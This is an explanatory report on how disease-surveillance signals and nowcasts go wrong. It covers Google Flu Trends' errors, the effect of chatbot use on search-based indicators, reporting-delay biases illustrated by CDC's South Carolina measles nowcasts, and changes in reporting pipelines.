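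*Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (2014) summarises the case its critics made in *Science* that March, that a more likely cause was Google's changes to its own search engine. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun suggesting related searches, so somebody who looked up flu might be offered a search for flu treatments. In February 2012 it reported that searches for symptoms such as "fever" and "cough" now returned possible diagnoses, which could lead people to look up the difference between a cold and flu. The critics found that searches for treatments and for telling a cold from flu closely tracked the errors in Flu Trends. The model assumed a fixed relationship between flu and searches, but Google was constantly changing its search engine and reported 86 changes in June and July 2012 alone.

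The panic in January 2013 can't fully explain overestimates that began in August 2011. In Olson and colleagues' figures, Flu Trends crossed their epidemic threshold eight weeks before CDC's data did in both 2011–12 and 2012–13. In the second season, it did so in late September, months before the emergency in New York.

The critics also argued that the 2009 version had already held up during media panics over bird flu in 2005–06 and swine flu in 2009. This is limited evidence, because Google fitted that version to data from both periods, so it could have adapted to them, and Cook and colleagues left the two most frantic weeks of 2009 out of their evaluation.

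Nobody outside Google could test the search-engine explanation properly, because Google never published its full list of queries. The critics had to rely on Google Correlate, a public tool that finds searches resembling a given curve, and it didn't return the example queries that Google had published. Kandula and Shaman's results also fit the explanation poorly. Across the country's regions, they found a larger mean squared error in 2010–11, before the June 2011 change, than in 2011–12. But mean squared error doesn't show direction, so the earlier errors may not have been overestimates.

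The errors most likely had two causes. A lasting shift, probably related to the search engine, pushed the estimates up from 2011, and a burst of anxious searching pushed them much higher in early 2013. Google attributed the errors to the anxious searching, which would explain why they were so much larger that winter than the one before. The evidence for the lasting shift is circumstantial, but anxious searching alone leaves about a year and a half of errors unexplained.

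### Search data as one input among several

The critics also tested whether Flu Trends was worth having. They compared its estimates with a simple model that used only old CDC reports and the time of year, and with a model that combined the two. Mean absolute error is the average size of the miss, here in percentage points of doctor visits:

| Model | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Flu Trends | 0.486 |
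| Lagged CDC data | 0.311 |
| Both combined | 0.232 |

Even three-week-old CDC data estimated current flu levels better than Flu Trends did. But the model that combined the two had 25% lower error than CDC data alone, so the searches contained information that the clinics' reports lacked, and the mistake was to use them without those reports. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* (2014) found a similar benefit with a model that was refitted continually. Adding Flu Trends to a model based on past flu levels cut the error by 16.0% to 52.7%, depending on how much recent history was used for fitting.

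Kandula and Shaman make the fullest defence of search data. They object that earlier studies compared Flu Trends with CDC's final figures, which were not yet available at the time, and argue that a fair test should also measure the error in CDC's first releases. Flu Trends still does poorly on that test. Its mean squared error was about 2.5 times that of the first releases when 2012–13 is excluded. In 2012–13 it was 5.847, against 0.175 for the first releases.

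They then corrected the Flu Trends estimates with a random forest, a method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. The inputs were the last three weeks of CDC data, the same three weeks of Flu Trends, and the new Flu Trends estimate. The correction cut the error by 44% overall, excluding 2012–13, and by 89% in 2012–13 according to the paper's results table (its abstract gives 80%). Adding the corrected estimates to forecasts for the next one to four weeks lowered their error by about 20%.

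In 2012–13, however, the corrected estimate had an error of 0.617, compared with 0.431 for an estimate from CDC data alone. Correction had greatly reduced the error, but a forecaster estimating the current week would still have done better without the search data. Search data made that season's longer-range forecasts slightly better, though the difference could be due to chance.

Using a random forest probably helped. It averages outcomes from its training data, so even a surge in searches can't push its estimate above the highest flu level in that data. For the same reason, it would underestimate a pandemic worse than any on record.

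Errors in a signal like this can also spread to models that use it as input. *Flexible Modeling of Epidemics with an Empirical Bayes Framework* (2015) describes a flu forecasting system that used Google Flu Trends in place of recent CDC figures that CDC had not yet released or might still revise. Google stopped publishing Flu Trends estimates in August 2015.

### Doctor visits and home tests

Clinic data can reliably correct search-based estimates only if they capture a stable share of illness. Cook and colleagues cite evidence that ILINet captured 61% of the illness in the first wave of 2009 but 43% in the second, because people with mild symptoms went to the doctor more readily when the virus was new. They call the difference slight, but taken at face value it means that the same amount of illness produced about 30% fewer recorded visits by the autumn. A search model compared with CDC's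 data over that period could seem to drift when only the clinic data had changed.

ILINet's figure is also a share of all visits, so it depends on how many people come in for other reasons. Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 people in a week, 30 of them with flu-like illness, which is 3%. If a lockdown makes 40% of the others postpone their appointments, the clinic sees 612 people, and the same 30 patients are now 4.9%. In the early months of COVID-19, several things could distort this figure. Routine care fell, people with mild illness avoided hospitals, and COVID-19 patients with a fever and a cough met the definition of flu-like illness. That definition was a loose proxy for flu even before the pandemic. *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States* (Ortiz, Zhou and colleagues, 2011) compared Flu Trends with laboratory results too, because flu-like illness does not necessarily track actual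 flu infections.

Laboratory counts avoid that problem but depend on who gets tested. American emergency departments ordered or gave a flu test in 2.5% of visits in 2013 and 10.9% in 2022, with the highest rates among children under six. Some of that rise may reflect more illness in 2022, but a fourfold increase in testing would raise the number of confirmed cases even if flu were no more common. A model fitted to confirmed cases from the earlier years would then overestimate how much flu there was.

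Home tests, by contrast, lower the count of reported cases, because positive results usually don't reach a laboratory or, therefore, a health department. If half the people who would have had a laboratory test switch to home tests over five weeks, reported cases fall by about 13% a week relative to infections. An epidemic growing by 10% a week then appears to be shrinking by about 4% a week. Home testing may also change who goes to the doctor, since a negative result may persuade someone to stay at home and a positive one may lead an older person to ask for antiviral drugs.

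Surveys can avoid some of these problems by asking people directly. In Britain's winter COVID-19 infection survey, most symptoms rose and fell much as Google searches for them did, but the searches generally peaked later than the symptoms. This delay is a problem because search data are valued mainly for their speed.

Tufte (2026), in a paper for a pandemic early-warning hackathon, tested four signals as COVID-19 went from an emergency to a routine disease between 2021 and 2024: web searches, Wikipedia page views, clinic reports of flu-like illness, and virus in wastewater. Only the swings in the wastewater signal stayed the same size relative to the disease. A hackathon paper is weak evidence on its own, but the pattern is plausible because the other three signals depend on people's habits.

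### Chatbots and AI summaries

Some people now ask chatbots health questions they might once have typed into a search engine. *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews* (2025) cites a survey of 2,002 American adults in which 32.6% had used a language model such as ChatGPT for a health question. Of those, 62% still usually went to a search engine first, while 14%, or fewer than 5% of all respondents, went to the language model first. In another survey, people who used ChatGPT for health information were 32.8 years old on average, against 39.1 for those who didn't. If younger people leave search engines first, the remaining searches will increasingly describe the illnesses of older people and those they look after. Losing searches from parents of small children would be worrying, because flu often spreads early among children.

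The search page is changing too, as Google now puts AI-written summaries above its results. eMarketer's *AI Overviews stumble on some health queries* cites a July 2025 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in which 65% of people who used search engines for medical symptoms had seen AI-generated answers. It also reports that by December 2025 a marketing firm found Google's summaries on 89% of health care keywords. This resembles the February 2012 change, when Google began answering symptom searches with possible diagnoses. A summary might reduce searches by answering a question that would otherwise have taken several, or increase them by suggesting follow-ups. Nobody can tell from search counts alone which effect is larger.

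Flu search data also depend on how much people search for other things. Google Trends, the public source of search data, reports a term's popularity relative to all searches, on a scale from 0 to 100 (*United States Influenza Search Patterns Since the Emergence of COVID-19*, 2022). If flu accounts for 700 of every million searches and a fifth of all other searches move to chatbots, flu's share rises by about 25%, even though the number of flu searches hasn't changed. If health questions move faster than the rest, flu's share falls instead.

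The most direct evidence of damage is in *Rising LLM Use Undermines Search-Based Indicators of Respiratory Hospitalizations* (Xu, Du and Gardner, 2026). As the use of language models rose, Google searches for symptoms became less useful for predicting later respiratory admissions, and this association was consistent across American states. The title states a cause that the evidence does not establish, because AI summaries spread over the same years as chatbots and people were also getting used to COVID-19. Whatever the cause, agencies that rely on search data have reason to recheck any model fitted before about 2023.

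Some recent models would not reveal such a decline. *Fusing meteorological factors and baidu search index with an adapted deformtime model* (Shen, Xiong and Sun, 2026) predicts flu-like illness in Beijing from weather and searches on the Chinese search engine Baidu. Its data run from 2010 to 2019, so they don't show how people in Beijing searched or sought care during or after the pandemic. *Can Symptom Search Trends Forecast Respiratory Virus Patient Counts?* (2026) tests whether searches can forecast rhinovirus cases in South Korea without past patient counts. This would help where official counts arrive late, but it leaves out the input that did most to correct Flu Trends.

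### Search data in early warning, 2024 to 2026

Search data remain attractive because they are fast and don't depend on a government's reporting system. In October 2025, while federal data were paused, PopHIVE's *What's the latest in respiratory virus trends?* (2025) used Google searches alongside hospital records, and both showed activity beginning to rise in Florida. But a Google feed of symptom searches had no county-level data for the winter weeks from mid-November 2022 to late February 2023, and Google filled the gap only in March 2025. According to Delphi's *Google Symptoms*, the documentation of a research group that redistributes the feed, it stopped updating after 16 November 2025, so a model that depended on it would have failed visibly rather than degraded silently.

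*A real-time early warning system to anticipate respiratory disease outbreaks* (Garrido-Garcia, Clemente and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, May 2026) describes the most ambitious recent system. The system covers flu-like illness and hospital admissions for flu and RSV in all 50 states. It ran live from August 2024 through the 2024–25 season and detected 98% of outbreak onsets, on average about five weeks ahead, and 97% of peaks, on average about two weeks ahead. More than 82% of its warnings were correct.

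Several design features should make it sturdier than Flu Trends. It uses traditional epidemiological data as well as searches and combines the votes of several methods, so one drifting query is less likely to trigger a warning. It also uses transfer learning, in which a model applies patterns from one setting to another with less data. It predicts when an outbreak will start or peak rather than how many people are ill. If people gradually made half as many flu searches, an estimate of the number ill would be badly wrong, but a sharp upturn might still be visible.

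*Using digital traces to build prospective and real-time county-level early warning systems* (Stolerman, Clemente and colleagues, 2023) describes the group's clearest guard against drift, which was to retrain its earlier COVID-19 model after every new outbreak and reassess how well each search term predicted the next one. The group did this because retraining had helped overcome the limitations of Flu Trends. A term that stops predicting outbreaks should lose influence at the next retraining. One of the two best single terms, "side effects of vaccine", preceded 62% of outbreaks but also produced 479 false alarms. That term is a good candidate to stop working, since searches for it presumably followed vaccination campaigns more than infections.

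That study also shows why a detection rate of 98% should be compared with the rate a simple method achieves. Its naive method, which raised an alarm whenever cases rose from one week to the next, gave early warning of 92% of county outbreaks but also raised 617 false alarms for 367 outbreaks. The full system gave early warning of only 69% but cut false alarms to 110. The 82% is therefore probably the more impressive figure in the 2026 results, although seasonal flu and RSV arrive every winter, which makes them easier to warn of correctly than COVID-19 was.

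However, retraining can reassess a term only after another outbreak, which for seasonal flu usually means once a year in each state, so a term whose meaning changes in October could distort the system's predictions all winter. The COVID-19 system defined an outbreak as a period in which Rt, calculated from reported cases, rose above 1. If people switch to home tests while infections grow, the reported cases may show no outbreak, and retraining will then treat the model's correct warning as a false alarm.

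## When reporting delays change under a nowcast

A nowcast can also go wrong if cases start taking longer to reach the data, even when people search, test and see doctors exactly as before.

### Filling in the reporting triangle

A nowcast starts from a table with a row for each date or week of an event, such as symptom onset, and a column for each length of reporting delay. Epidemiologists call this table the reporting triangle because the cells for long delays after recent events are still empty. The invented example below shows the table at the end of week 4. Half of all cases are reported in the week of onset, and the rest follow within two weeks.

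| Week of onset | Reported same week | One week later | Two weeks later | Reported so far | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 60 | 36 | 24 | 120 | 120 |
| 3 | 75 | 45 | – | 120 | 150 |
| 4 | 90 | – | – | 90 | 180 |

As in the earlier backfill example, the incomplete counts make a growing outbreak appear to shrink.

Let F(d) be the share of a week's cases that arrive within d weeks. Weeks 1 and 2 are complete, and they give an F(0) of 50% and an F(1) of 80%. If n cases have arrived after d weeks, the estimate of the eventual total is

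N = n / F(d)

For week 3 this is 120 / 0.80 = 150, and for week 4 it is 90 / 0.50 = 180. Both are correct because the delays in this example never change.

The calculation does not use the information about recent delays in weeks 3 and 4. *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* (Johnson, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses the chain ladder, a method known from insurance claims, which includes those weeks. The method fills the empty cells one column at a time, comparing two columns only in weeks for which both are known. In weeks 1 to 3, 185 cases arrived in the week of onset and 111 arrived a week later, a ratio of 0.6. Week 4 should therefore gain 90 × 0.6 = 54 cases next week. The method fills the last column the same way, using weeks 1 and 2.

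The method bases the spread of its prediction intervals on the size of its recent errors. To measure those errors, it repeats the calculation as of earlier dates and compares each result with the cases that were reported later.

The latest dates are the hardest to estimate because dividing by a small F magnifies chance variation. One extra early report adds 1.25 cases to the estimate when F is 80% and ten when F is 10%. If a date has no reported cases yet, n / F(d) is zero however many will be reported later, so the method needs a separate adjustment for such dates.

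### Why recent delays look too short

An analyst might estimate F more simply by pooling every case reported so far and calculating the share that arrived within each delay. In the table, 275 of the 430 cases arrived in the week of onset, which gives an F(0) of 64% instead of 50%. The estimate is too high because the pool includes the quick reports from week 4 but not the slow ones, which haven't arrived yet. This is called right truncation. It lowers the nowcast for week 4 to 141 cases, when the eventual total is 180.

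The bias is worse when an outbreak is growing, because recent weeks then make up more of the pooled data. With the same true delays as before, the pooled estimate of F(0) is 53% if cases halve every week for four weeks, 61% if they are steady, and 74% if they double every week. A nowcast that ignores truncation therefore underestimates cases most when an agency most needs to know how fast they are rising.

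*Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) cites work in which ignoring truncation made the estimated mean delay up to 50% too short when an epidemic with long delays was growing fast. Truncation also affects estimates of other delays. For COVID-19 in early 2020, the estimated average time from infection to symptoms was 3.49 days without correcting for truncation and 4.69 days with the correction.

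The correction takes account of which delays an analyst could have seen. Let f(d) be the share of cases with a delay of exactly d. For a case with onset at time t, in data as they stand at time T, the probability of observing a delay of d is

f(d) / F(T − t)

In the example, the week 3 cases reported so far have delays of zero or one week, so the expected share with no delay is 0.50 / 0.80, or 62.5%, which matches the 75 out of 120 in the table. For week 4, the expected share is 0.50 / 0.50, or 100%, and it would be 100% whatever the true value of F(0). The newest cases therefore provide no information about how long delays are now.

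Grouping cases by report date instead of onset date causes a related problem called dynamical bias. In a growing outbreak, most people whose cases are reported today fell ill recently, so their delays are short. Charniga and colleagues recommend correcting for only one of the two biases, because correcting for both makes delays look too long. In a nowcast, F would then be too low and the estimated number of cases too high.

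### When the delays really lengthen

A correction for truncation recovers the delays that past cases had. It can't reveal that new cases are taking longer.

Suppose the 120 cases reported for week 3 come from an overloaded laboratory. The nowcast still assumes an F(1) of 80% and estimates 150 cases. If the backlog has cut F(1) to 50%, the true count is 240 and the nowcast is 37.5% too low. The reports fit both explanations equally well, since 150 × 0.80 and 240 × 0.50 are both 120. Ascertainment poses the same problem for counts of infections, but unlike missed infections, delayed cases are eventually reported. An analyst who expects 30 more cases for week 3 and receives 120 will know that the delays have changed.

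A nowcasting model takes time to learn that reporting delays have lengthened, because the length of a delay is known only once the report arrives. Until the model has learned the new delays, its nowcasts will be too low. Once it has, it can overestimate cases when the laboratory catches up. For example, if there are 150 cases and 120 are reported promptly, a model that now assumes only 50% are reported promptly estimates 240.

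Backlogs are also most likely when cases surge, because the same staff have more tests to process and more patients to interview. Truncation and the real increase in delays then both push the nowcast down.

### Measles in South Carolina

CDC's nowcasts of a measles outbreak in South Carolina failed this way in live use. The outbreak lasted from October 2025 to March 2026 and, with 997 reported cases, was the largest in the United States in about 30 years. About twice a week, the state's health department sent CDC a line list, a table with one row per patient. From 19 December, the list gave the date of each patient's rash and the date the department learned of the case. The typical gap between the two dates was two to three days, and about 93% of cases reached the department within 14 days, according to Miller, Routledge and colleagues in *Use of Nowcasting to Estimate Real-Time Transmission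 Trends During a Measles Outbreak*.

CDC used EpiNow2, a software package that estimates daily cases and Rt together. The team later compared each nowcast with the list of 17 March 2026, which it treated as final. The table shows six of the 12 nowcasts. The second column gives the share of cases from the previous 14 days that were already on the list. The last column gives the number of those 14 days on which the final daily count fell inside the model's 90% interval.

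| Date of list | Recent cases on the list | Cumulative cases on the list | Nowcast (90% interval) | Final count | Days covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December | 76.5% | 153 | 168 (125–226) | 185 | 14 of 14 |
| 6 January | 25.7% | 223 | 249 (197–319) | 424 | 10 of 14 |
| 13 January | 45.6% | 383 | 432 (335–558) | 611 | 8 of 14 |
| 16 January | 54.2% | 466 | 545 (430–705) | 701 | 11 of 14 |
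| 23 January | 64.9% | 633 | 721 (581–911) | 835 | 14 of 14 |
| 6 February | 82.3% | 884 | 929 (789–1,100) | 936 | 14 of 14 |

Between 23 December and 6 January, the true total more than doubled, probably because of holiday gatherings, while reporting fell behind. The final count for 6 January was 105 cases above the top of the nowcast's interval. Coverage was lowest a week later, when the 90% intervals contained the final count on only 57% of days.

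A rough calculation explains most of the model's error on 6 January. About 239 people fell ill in the two weeks before that date, but only about 61 of them were on the list. Dividing 61 by December's completeness of 76.5% gives 80 cases, close to the total of about 87 that CDC's model reached by adding 26 cases to those on the list. The model was correcting for roughly December's delays when three-quarters of the recent cases were missing.

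The interval's width fell from 60% of the nowcast on 23 December to 49% on 6 January, so the nowcast appeared slightly more certain as it became much less accurate.

The backlog may also not have shown up in the delays that CDC measured. Those delays ended on the day the department learned of a case, but the case still had to reach CDC's list with a date of rash, which staff often added after an investigation. CDC excluded cases without that date, up to 10% of a list. A longer wait at this stage would have left cases out of the nowcast without lengthening the measured delay. The English mpox team had a similar problem with missing onset dates.

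CDC's treatment of delays introduced errors in both directions. The team did not correct for right truncation, which tends to make F too high and the nowcast too low. It also left 36.7% of cases out of the delay estimate because contact tracers had identified these people before their rash appeared, so their delays were negative. Excluding these early reports would tend to make F too low and the nowcast too high. The errors that lowered the nowcast were evidently larger, because the median nowcast was below the final count on all 12 dates. Truncation is unlikely to explain the January miss, though, since delays of two or three days leave little to truncate in a two-week period.

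The nowcasts were also slow to show the decline. Cases peaked on 13–14 January, but the nowcasts of 16 and 23 January did not show a fall, and the first "likely decreasing" label came on 27 January. A backlog of the newest cases doesn't explain this delay well, because it would have made the outbreak seem to decline too early. However, missing cases from early January could have made the later ones look like growth. Miller and colleagues suggest that a method allowing faster changes in Rt might have done better.

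### What the nowcasts got right

In December the provisional counts showed cases falling, but the nowcasts of 19 and 23 December labelled the outbreak "likely increasing", and the total then rose from 185 to 424 in two weeks. In early January the Rt estimates still showed growth, although the case estimates were far too low. In late January and February the model labelled the outbreak as declining while reports were still incomplete, and the final data confirmed the decline.

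A nowcast can get the trend right even when its estimates are far off. If the model assumes F is 80% but it is actually 50% every week, every estimate is too low by the same proportion, and growth from week to week still looks correct. The trend can be wrong when the actual F changes from week to week. In South Carolina, reporting fell behind, but cases were rising so quickly that the growth was still visible.

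The state kept its staffing high over the holidays partly because of the December nowcasts. It also began hiring more case investigators and contact tracers, according to *Partnerships*, a CDC page on the agency's work with health departments. The later nowcasts helped the state scale back in February and March.

The median nowcast was closer to the final total than the provisional count was on all 12 dates. On 16 and 23 January, it reduced the shortfall by about 11 percentage points. However, the provisional counts were easy to improve on because they were always too low. Adding 5% to each one would also have brought it closer to the final total every time, though the nowcast was closer still on all but one date. The evidence on direction is more impressive, but it rests on a visual comparison with the final case counts.

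### Shorter memories and noisier estimates

One remedy for changing delays is to train the model only on recent data. Suppose F drops suddenly from 80% to 50%, and a model averages F over the last eight weeks, only one of which came after the drop. Its estimate of F is about 76%, so 120 reported cases give a nowcast of 157. With a two-week window, the estimate is 65% and the nowcast is 185, which is closer to the true 240.

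Shorter windows contain fewer cases, so the estimate of F is noisier. If reports arrive independently, the standard error of F estimated from m complete cases is the square root of F(1 − F) / m. When F is 80%, that is 4 percentage points with 100 cases and 8 points with 25. If the estimate is off by up to one standard error, the nowcast for 120 reports ranges from 143 to 158 with 100 complete cases, and from 136 to 167 with 25. Nowcasts from a model with a short window will therefore fluctuate more even when reporting is stable.

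Johnson and colleagues measured this trade-off on German COVID-19 admissions from November 2021 to April 2022. They trained their default model on 120 days of data. The table gives each alternative's WIS relative to the default's.

| Change to the default | All age groups | Ages 0–4 |
|---|---|---|
| Half as much training data | 1.08 | 1.16 |
| Twice as much training data | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Complete rows of the triangle only | 1.04 | 0.90 |
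| Delays borrowed from national data | 1.14 | 2.28 |
| Separate delays for each weekday | 0.93 | 1.09 |

Here the longer window performed better, especially for small children, who had the fewest admissions and so the noisiest delays. Halving the data also cut the coverage of the 95% intervals from 96% to 90%.

Lopez, Bastos and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *A roadmap to account for reporting delays for public health situational awareness*. They ran nowcasts on 321 datasets of COVID-19 cases in six American states and dengue cases in Puerto Rico. Learning from the full history gave the worst scores. The best approach set the longest delay each week from the most recent reports and used a training window only one week longer than that delay.

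The difference probably reflects how the delays changed. In the German data they shifted gradually, and noise was worst in the small age groups. The American data had sudden jumps. Nearly all of Florida's cases from autumn and winter 2020 took at least 15 weeks to arrive, and between 10% and 25% of Michigan's cases from spring 2021 came in nearly a year late. Old data are a poor guide after a jump like that but remain useful when delays are steady. Even in the American study, learning from the full history did best about 20% of the time in Puerto Rico.

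Training on recent data did not solve the problem either. Lopez and colleagues found that 19% of nowcasts failed even with the best settings, where failure meant giving the eventual count a probability below 1 in 10,000. The 95% intervals from those settings contained the eventual count only 84% of the time, even after the team excluded every nowcast date on which any version of the model failed.

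Borrowing delays from a larger population also reduces noise, but it assumes that the delays are the same. In Germany the mean delay was 3.7 days for children under five and 5.9 days for people aged 35 to 59, and applying the national delays to the children more than doubled the nowcast error for that group. Estimating delays for several groups together is less drastic. In nowcasts of Puerto Rico's 2024 dengue outbreak, this generally performed better than separate models where there were few cases (Tran, Detmar and colleagues, 2026, *Lessons learned from real-time nowcasting*).

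### Models that let delays vary

A model can also let the delay distribution change over time, and software for this exists. But long delays still take a long time to observe, and a more flexible model can fit a quiet weekend as a change in reporting.

The clearest case is norovirus in England in winter 2023–24. In *An application of nowcasting methods*, Mellor, Tang and colleagues (2025) made nowcasts every Sunday, when about 20% of the week's cases had not yet been reported. They compared two models that corrected for the delay, a time-series model that left out the last seven days of data and forecast them instead, and a baseline that repeated the previous week's counts.

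| Model | Mean daily WIS |
|---|---|
| Statistical model with fixed delays | 2.29 |
| Average of the three main models | 2.64 |
| epinowcast, a Bayesian delay model | 3.03 |
| Forecast that ignores partial data | 4.57 |
| Baseline | 7.73 |

Over the whole winter, the forecast had twice the error of the best delay model. But in the week ending 14 January 2024, early reports were unusually low. Both delay models treated this as a fall in cases, so their estimates were too low. The forecast was unaffected because it did not use those reports. Johnson and colleagues later ran their own method on the same data, and it failed on that date too. Averaging the three main models reduced the error but scored slightly worse than the best model over the winter.

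Mellor and colleagues suggest that epinowcast's optional time-varying delays might have helped, but they used fixed delays and so didn't test this. Probably no delay model could have detected the problem from that Sunday's data alone, since early counts can be low either because fewer people are ill or because laboratories are slower.

A second signal could settle the question if it arrived without delay. The team tried symptom reports from NHS 111 online, an English health advice service, but these raised the forecast's error from 4.57 to 10.28, worse than the baseline. Search data had similar problems alone but helped when modellers combined them with clinic reports.

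### Truncation corrections and wider intervals

Correcting for truncation is easier than the other remedies, and agencies have little reason to omit it. EpiNow2's documentation describes a function that makes this correction when fitting delays. The correction makes estimates somewhat unstable because it has to infer a tail of long delays that nobody has yet observed. Charniga and colleagues note that even the method they recommend estimates the mean less well when growth is very fast and delays are long.

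An analyst can avoid truncation by learning only from weeks that are already complete. In the German results, this approach scored 4% worse on average. It tended to do better when delays were stable and worse when they were changing, because the discarded weeks were the ones that reflected the change.

Wider intervals would better reflect the uncertainty from changing delays, but they would be less useful. If F could be anywhere from 50% to 80%, the range for 120 reported cases is 150 to 240. If F could fall to 25%, roughly its level in South Carolina on 6 January, the upper end rises to 480. An agency that published such a range every week would rarely be wrong, but it would learn little in the many weeks when reporting was normal.

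Intervals based on past errors, by contrast, stay narrow until the model has made a large error and enough reports have arrived to reveal it. Coding mistakes can also make them wrong. While rebuilding a simple nowcast that had run in Germany's COVID-19 nowcasting hub, Johnson and colleagues found a bug that affected the spread of its predictions. Their corrected version had a 12% lower WIS nationally. The original had still performed competitively with more complex models in the hub, so the bug was not apparent from its ranking there.

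Some failures can be predicted from the nowcast itself. Lopez and colleagues found that failure was most likely when the interval was wide relative to recent case numbers and the epidemic curve was erratic. In held-out data, a simple model using these features and the number of recent cases identified 84% of failures and 96% of sound nowcasts. The test excluded Florida because its errors were so extreme. Such a check can support a decision to withhold an estimate, but it would be less likely to catch a failure like South Carolina's, where the interval was narrower relative to recent cases on the day of the largest miss.

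Lopez and colleagues recommend asking surveillance staff, before running the model, whether they expect a large batch of late reports, and not producing a nowcast if they do. The staff who process the reports may know about a backlog weeks before it can affect the estimated delays.

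## When the rules, reporters or software behind a count change

A pipeline change is a change in definitions, reporting duties, reporters, software or publication that alters the data fed to a model. When reports are late, analysts can check a nowcast against the count once it settles, but a pipeline change can alter the settled count too. When a hospital switches software, for example, the number of flu cases in a model's input file can double or halve, even though the switch doesn't affect how many people have flu.

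Most pipeline changes leave one of four traces in the data.

| Trace | Typical cause | What a model tends to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Step | A new case definition or reporting duty | A sudden outbreak or collapse |
| Slow slide | Clinics or hospitals join or leave | A gradual trend in the disease |
| Gap or frozen value | A feed stops | No disease, or a plateau |
| False dip, then a spike | Lost files, then a backlog | A decline, then explosive growth |

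### The step in hospital admissions

American hospitals report admissions for respiratory viruses to the National Healthcare Safety Network (NHSN), the CDC system whose numbers FluSight forecasts. The federal requirement to report ended on 1 May 2024, though CDC still strongly encouraged hospitals to send data (*COVID-19 Hospital Data Reporting*, 2024). The requirement returned on 1 November 2024, with RSV added to COVID-19 and flu. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) can end the Medicare agreement of a hospital that consistently fails to report.

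RSV numbers jumped sharply when reporting became mandatory again. So few hospitals had reported RSV voluntarily that data from the voluntary period undercount admissions by a factor of perhaps 100, according to Delphi's *National Healthcare Safety Network Respiratory Hospitalizations*.

A step like this can distort a model for years. Suppose true RSV admissions peak at 2,000 a week every winter, but the hundredfold undercount applied throughout winter 2023–24, so the data show a peak of 20 that winter and 2,000 in each of the next two. A model that predicts this winter's peak by averaging the last three gives 1,340, a third too low. Many models use logarithms because epidemics grow multiplicatively. Averaging the logarithms gives about 431, nearly 80% too low, even though mandatory reporting resumed two years ago.

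Modellers can replace years of unreliable counts with data from another source, but they then have to choose where to join the two. *Beyond Single-Pathogen Forecasts* (2026), a study of South Carolina, used state hospital records for earlier RSV admissions and CDC's numbers from the week ending 28 September 2024, five weeks before reporting became mandatory. If the state's hospitals reported RSV as rarely as others did that October, the joined series has a false dip just before the winter rise.

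The lapse also left CDC without comprehensive hospital data for the summer of 2024, according to its *2024-2025 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook*. The size of that summer's COVID-19 wave mattered for the winter because recently infected people would have some immunity. CDC inferred the missing admissions in two ways and built a scenario on each. The table compares both scenarios with what happened, using figures from CDC's *2024-2025 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation*.

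| Source for summer admissions | Peak weekly admissions per 100,000 | Timing of peak |
|---|---|---|
| A small group of hospitals | 7.2–9.7 | Late December |
| Emergency department visits | 4.2–5.8 | Mid-January |
| Observed, NHSN | 5.5 | Week ending 4 January |

The choice of substitute changed the expected peak by about 70%. Using emergency visits gave the better estimate, probably because they reflected how large the summer wave had been. CDC presented both results as scenarios rather than forecasts, but a hospital reading the outlook in August had no way to tell which substitute was more reliable.

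Switching data sources can also create a step. On 10 May 2024, CDC moved one of its public pages from NHSN to RESP-NET, a network covering a sample of hospitals. The following winter, COVID-19 admissions peaked at 5.5 per 100,000 in NHSN and 4.2 in RESP-NET. A chart that changed source that week would have shown a 24% fall with no change in the disease.

### The step from a new definition

A new case definition also shifts the count suddenly, but by an amount that can vary. Until the 2021–22 season, CDC's definition of influenza-like illness excluded patients whose symptoms had a known cause other than flu. Without that exclusion, someone with a fever, a cough and a positive COVID-19 test could count as a case.

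Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 people in a week. Thirty have a fever and cough with no other known cause, and 20 more have the same symptoms and confirmed COVID-19. The old definition leaves out the COVID-19 patients and gives 3%, while the new one includes them and gives 5%. In another week, with five such COVID-19 patients instead of 20, the figures are 3% and 3.5%. The new figure is 67% higher than the old one in the first week and 17% higher in the second, so no single conversion factor links the two definitions.

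Changes in disease categories are a larger problem in old records. *A century of weekly notifiable disease incidence data by province in Canada* lists 37 subtypes for meningitis alone, with one to 15 appearing in any given year. A rise in one subtype may only mean that officials began counting it separately.

### Slow slides as reporters join and leave

Gradual changes are harder to document because no single week looks odd. A near example comes from the English network of family doctors run by the Royal College of General Practitioners, which rebuilt its data extraction software after problems during 2014. RCGP's *RSC annual report 2014-2015* used a 2015 extract that covered a larger population, and warned that its figures would differ from the weekly reports published in 2014. The network also changed how it imported data in May 2016, and RCGP's *RSC annual report 2015-2016* warned of slight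 differences from that season's weekly reports. The discrepancy came to light when staff extracted the data again. A model trained on the annual series and then run on the weekly one would have learned from a different patient population than the one it was predicting for.

Participation can differ greatly even within one system. Of 15,100 American nursing homes in November 2024, 92.9% reported COVID-19 vaccination coverage, but only 59.4% reported it for flu and 51.8% for RSV, where reporting was voluntary (*Coverage with Influenza, Respiratory Syncytial Virus, and COVID-19 Vaccines*). The homes that volunteered resembled the rest in region, size and the social vulnerability of their areas. This supports using their percentage of vaccinated residents to estimate coverage in all homes, but their number of vaccinated residents would still be far below the total for all homes.

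Hospital admissions are totals, so this problem can affect them. Dividing by the number of hospitals reporting, which Delphi publishes alongside the admissions, corrects for it if the hospitals that stop reporting are typical, but can mislead if they are not. Suppose 5,000 hospitals report 10,000 admissions, or two each, and then 1,000 small hospitals averaging half an admission each stop reporting. The total falls 5%, to 9,500, and the average rises 19%, to about 2.4, even though actual admissions have not changed.

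A better comparison uses only the hospitals that reported in both weeks. Those 4,000 hospitals together had 9,500 admissions in each week, which gives the correct growth rate of zero. However, this method needs data for individual hospitals, and many forecasters receive only state totals.

### Databases that stop without notice

When a data feed stops, the software that reads it may fill the missing weeks with zeros, which makes the disease seem to vanish. It may instead repeat the last value, which makes cases seem to level off.

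Suppose a wastewater reading freezes at 100 while the true level grows by 10% a week. After six weeks the true level is 177, but a model fitted to recent readings estimates no growth and still predicts 100. As with falling ascertainment, its forecasts match the feed exactly, and any intervals based on its recent errors narrow. When the feed resumes, the reading jumps 77%, which looks like an outbreak.

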